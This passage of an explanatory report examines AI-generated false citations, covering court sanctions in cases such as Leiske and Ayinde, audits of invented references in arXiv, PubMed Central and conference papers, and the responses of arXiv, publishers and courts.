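As invented cases become rarer or easier to catch, false statements about real cases may make up more of the problem. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out invented citations, quotations and legal claims in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false claims.

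The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that the financial interests of the people who run a company almost always align with the company's. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). He had left the checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but didn't penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports. His clients had still won the ruling he wrote the brief for, so a false authority doesn't always mean that the argument is wrong.

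Government lawyers have made similar errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a brief opposing a request for more documents attributed a legal principle and the words "may exist" to a real decision that contains neither. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who said he had filed a draft by mistake to explain invented quotations, and did not disclose that they came from AI. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

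These rulings don't establish that false claims about real decisions have become more common. In *Mata*, nearly all the real decisions cited in the filing already failed to support its claims, but the invented ones drew the attention. A false claim about a real decision is also harder to find than an invented decision, because somebody has to read the decision, so a count based on what judges notice will probably miss more of these errors.

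### Consequences for lawyers and clients

How a lawyer responds when an error is found can matter as much as the error itself. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had quickly disclosed AI errors and taken full responsibility, and contrasted this with the silence in *Mata*. In November, a judge in the same court found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

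Fines are usually small because Rule 11, the federal rule on false filings, limits a sanction to what is enough to deter others. Judges can also remove lawyers from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that, after three faulty filings, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

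Invented citations can harm clients more than their lawyers. In *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a lawyer for workers with a wage claim used AI-generated citations in a motion to approve their settlement. The judge fined the lawyer $250 and struck the motion, which delayed the settlement (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*). In *Ader*, the court made both the clients and their lawyers compensate the other side, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

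In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. England's High Court set out the possible penalties and held that it had grounds to start contempt proceedings, but decided not to. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that in November a senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search.

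*Commit or Abstain?* notes that the documented cases also include judges' orders. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on two decisions that didn't exist. This is more serious than a brief that cites invented cases, because the invented law had already helped decide someone's case.

### Who has to check

American lawyers already have to check what they file. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it supports the legal claims. In *Leiske*, Judge Will held that a lawyer can't hand this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

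When a lawyer doesn't check that the cited cases exist, opponents, law clerks and judges have to do it. Proving that a case doesn't exist can take longer than finding one that does, because the searcher has to rule out every place where it might be.

People without lawyers are the least able to check citations, since they often can't afford commercial databases and may not know that AI invents cases. Free archives such as CourtListener help, but Liu and colleagues found that gaps in public data limited even their best automated checker. The checker, which ran on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the false citations in their test set. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, even though roughly a quarter of the citations were false.

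Some courts have responded with extra rules that require people to disclose their use of AI. Delaware's Court of Chancery issued such an order in *An v. Archblock*, after a man representing himself attributed quotations and rulings to real cases that didn't contain them. Other rules cover citations whether or not AI wrote them. A Florida rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, and Texas has proposed that signers also vouch for the quotations and holdings they cite.

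The main objection to these rules is that they repeat a duty lawyers already have. *Mata* supports this objection, since LoDuca swore that the filing was true without reading the cases, and could have signed another certificate just as easily. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite courts' standing orders on AI. That doesn't prove the orders are useless, because there might have been more false filings without them.

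Disclosure rules are also weak because a lawyer may not know or admit that AI played a part. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a brief by a lawyer who denied using AI to write the section that cited them. The court never established where the cases came from. It removed them and the arguments that relied on them, referred the lawyer for possible discipline, and repeated that the duty to verify applies with or without AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

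A rule about verification avoids that problem. It may also help people who represent themselves, who are less likely than lawyers to know what their signature certifies, but only if it explains how to look up a case for free. For lawyers, the better argument for such a rule is that it can explicitly cover quotations and holdings, so that nobody can treat removing the quotation marks as a correction.

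## How far have invented references entered published research?

In 2025, probably less than 1% of the references in most large research archives were invented, but that still amounts to well over 100,000 a year. Moderators and reviewers miss many of them. Google Scholar already lists some, and other papers cite them, but there is little evidence yet that language models have learned them in training.

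### Subtracting the ordinary errors

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The rest were a 10% sample of journal articles in PubMed Central.

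Because the researchers' software also misses some real works, they counted only the increase in unmatched titles since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out:

chance of no match = usual rate for the cited journal or conference + increase since November 2022

The first term keeps a shift toward citing obscure journals from being counted as a rise in invented references. Suppose 1% of references normally go unmatched and the share rises to 1.39%. The increase of 0.39 percentage points means that 390 of every 100,000 references would count as invented.

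| Archive | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025, so the total of 146,932 invented references for that year is partly a forecast. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and extended it to December.

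They call it conservative because the software ignored small differences in titles and false authors attached to real titles. But they also attribute the whole increase to language models, so the estimate would be too high if, for example, databases had become slower to add new papers. Language models are still the most likely main cause, because the rate rose fastest from mid-2024 and was higher in arXiv subfields where more of the abstracts seemed to be AI-written (correlation 0.44).

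### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

The social sciences and computer science had the highest rates. In most affected papers, only a few references were false. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

The researchers also compared affected papers with others from the same month and field. Before 2023, last authors on affected papers had published less than last authors on the other papers, with between 27% fewer papers (PubMed Central) and 73% fewer (SSRN). By 2025 the gap had largely closed, so these authors had sharply increased their output. Authors working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newer researchers may be less able to recognise a false title, and a small team has fewer people to notice one.

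Author names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. The researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and they were somewhat more likely to have male names.

This fits the popularity bias that models show when they name real works, but the matching method may exaggerate it. The researchers accepted a match only if the person had written something close to the citing paper's subject, which a prolific author is more likely to have done by chance. The real references in affected papers also favoured prominent authors, which is better evidence because real references don't depend on chance matches.

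### Audits of conference papers

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) audited all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They focused on references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, whose records are fairly complete. Their software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. They checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first false one in each paper.

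Sakai and colleagues found false references in 295 papers. These were 20 of the 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 of the 10,606 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. These figures are minimums, since the software skipped many references. They counted a reference as false if the closest real work differed in at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, so some of the references may be corrupted rather than fabricated.

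Computing education shows a similar rise on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 false references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, looked at what was wrong with such references. The data came from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software. It had scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reported 100 false references in 53 of them. Ansari classified them as follows:

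| Main fault | References |
|---|---|
| Wholly fabricated | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 |
| Working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Template text left unfilled | 2 |
| Plausible title for a work that doesn't exist | 1 |

One reference with unfilled template text gave its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Between three and five reviewers had read each paper.

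The boundaries between these classes are loose. Ansari sorted the references alone, and one reference described as totally fabricated has a working identifier, which that class's definition rules out. Ansari also reports that every false reference combined several kinds of deception, but the method guaranteed this result by giving each reference a second label.

### Why the audits give different rates

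*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an audit by *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI. Software ranked more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references looked. The journalists checked the top 100 by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. If the same share of the full sample, 65 of more than 4,000, held for the about 7 million scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number is probably higher, since the journalists did not check several hundred less suspicious publications.

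| Audit | What it counted | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Increase in titles that software couldn't find | 0.21% to 1.91% of references (August) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with a nonexistent or badly wrong reference | 2.59% of papers |
| Ansari, using GPTZero's data | Papers with a false reference | 1.1% of papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | Papers citing a nonexistent work, among the 100 most suspicious | 1.6% of papers |

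A share of references can't be compared with a share of papers. If 0.39% of references were invented and the errors were independent, about 15% of papers with 42 references would contain at least one (1 − 0.9961⁴²). But false references cluster in certain papers, so the share of papers would be lower. The audits also covered different fields and used different rules for what to check and what to count as false.

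Two audits of PubMed Central produced very different estimates. One put the rate of invented references at 0.27%, which is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since each paper has about 51 references. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, largely because it could detect invented references only if they had a PubMed number.

### What moderators and reviewers miss

arXiv's moderators don't check references systematically, but they do reject many of the papers with false ones. In August 2025, the rate of invented references was 2.2% in rejected submissions, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got through.

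The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and were later published in journals. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Rates were lower in the journals with the greatest scientific impact, but did not vary consistently with impact across the broad middle range.

Publishers may catch more than this suggests. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers. Both findings can be true because journals also keep out false references by rejecting papers, and the bioRxiv comparison includes only papers that journals accepted.

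### From a published error to a model's answer

An invented reference could return to language models in four steps, but the evidence is much stronger for the first three than for the last.

1. A paper with the reference gets published. Every audit above has observed this.
2. A database lists the invented work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that Google Scholar entries with no real publication behind them have increased steeply since 2024.
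3. Other authors cite it. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", which at least two papers cite. This doesn't show that either paper's authors found it in Google Scholar.
4. A model learns the reference in training and offers it to new users. This is still conjecture.

Ansari gives one possible example of the fourth step. A false reference to a paper called "Neuralrgb-d" appeared both in a NeurIPS 2025 paper and in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the reference. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from the preprint. But the NeurIPS authors could have copied it from the preprint themselves or found it through a search tool, or two models could have invented the same plausible title. The preprint's number dates it to December 2024, only a year before the conference, which left little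 time for a developer to train a model on it and for the NeurIPS authors to use that model.

A model is also unlikely to recall a reference that appeared only once or twice in its training data, but it becomes more likely to do so as more papers repeat the reference. Repetition can hide false references from auditors too. The software in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepted any title that at least three Google Scholar records mentioned, so it would have counted an invented work as real if enough papers had cited it.

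### How a citation changes a model's answer

An invented reference could also affect how a model treats the claim attached to it. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* by giving seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appeared alone, with a real citation, or with a fabricated one. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

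Both kinds of citation raised every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims. The worst combination was a true claim with a fabricated citation, which raised errors by 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

When a false claim came with a fabricated citation, error rates fell by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama, Claude and GPT. They rose by up to 4.6 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and hardly changed for DeepSeek.

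Khurana and colleagues suggest that citations made the first three models examine false claims more carefully. But these models also made many more mistakes on true claims, where careful checking should have helped too. They may simply have become more inclined to reject any claim that came with a citation. The judging model also received details of the source, so it may have marked some answers wrong for repeating an invented citation, even when they were right about the claim.

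### The rules in late 2026

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Invented references count as such evidence. After the ban, these authors can post a paper only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it. Dietterich told Nature that moderators would consider appeals. Tay notes that the announcement appeared on the social network X, not on a formal page of arXiv's website.

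Since 1 October, arXiv has also limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes it as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September. They rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

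An earlier arXiv rule bars computer science review papers that haven't passed peer review. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI-generated text was more common in review papers than in other papers, but that AI-generated non-review papers outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. The rule therefore doesn't cover most AI-generated papers.

The organisers of the ICLR 2026 conference used GPTZero's software to screen more than 700,000 references in submissions. The software flagged about 9,000 of them, in around 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected every paper found to contain an invented reference, but declined to say how many they rejected. The ACL conferences let authors correct their papers after publication.

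Publishers treat invented references differently. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain them. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript or ask for a revision, and Wiley may ask the author about minor problems. One Taylor & Francis journal, the *Review of International Political Economy*, also bars authors from resubmitting the work. Its co-editor rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over false references.

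Publishers can correct or retract work that is already in print. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references. The *International Dental Journal* corrected rather than retracted a paper with one corrupted reference, which a co-author traced to a suggestion from a language model.

### Should one false reference be enough for a penalty?

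Dietterich's main argument for the ban is that references are easy to check. He suggested in the interview with Nature that authors who skip this step may have skipped other checks too. Citing a nonexistent work also proves that the authors didn't read it, whether the reference came from a chatbot or a database. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, supports the ban as a measure against paper mills.

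Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties for a few false references because authors can pick them up from Google Scholar or reference-management software without using AI. They prefer corrections and automatic checks before submission. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the economist Jim Miller compares the offence to speeding and argues that it shouldn't end a career.

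A ban is also hard to enforce fairly. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, told Times Higher Education that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain invented references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they punish only a few offenders, the ban won't deter many others. The ban would be especially hard on new researchers, who cite more invented works and may find it harder to get a paper accepted elsewhere first.

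A single false reference is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence that the rest of a paper is unreliable. Authors copied references without reading the works long before chatbots, as the hundreds of citations of Elsevier's made-up example show. It would be fairer to first ask the authors for a copy of the cited work, and to require a correction if they can't supply one. A ban is easier to justify when a paper has many invented references, or when they appear alongside a chatbot's leftover remarks. A penalty is also easier to justify when the references are the data, as in a systematic review. According to Naddaf and Quill, the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that inventing references in such cases amounts to fabricating data.
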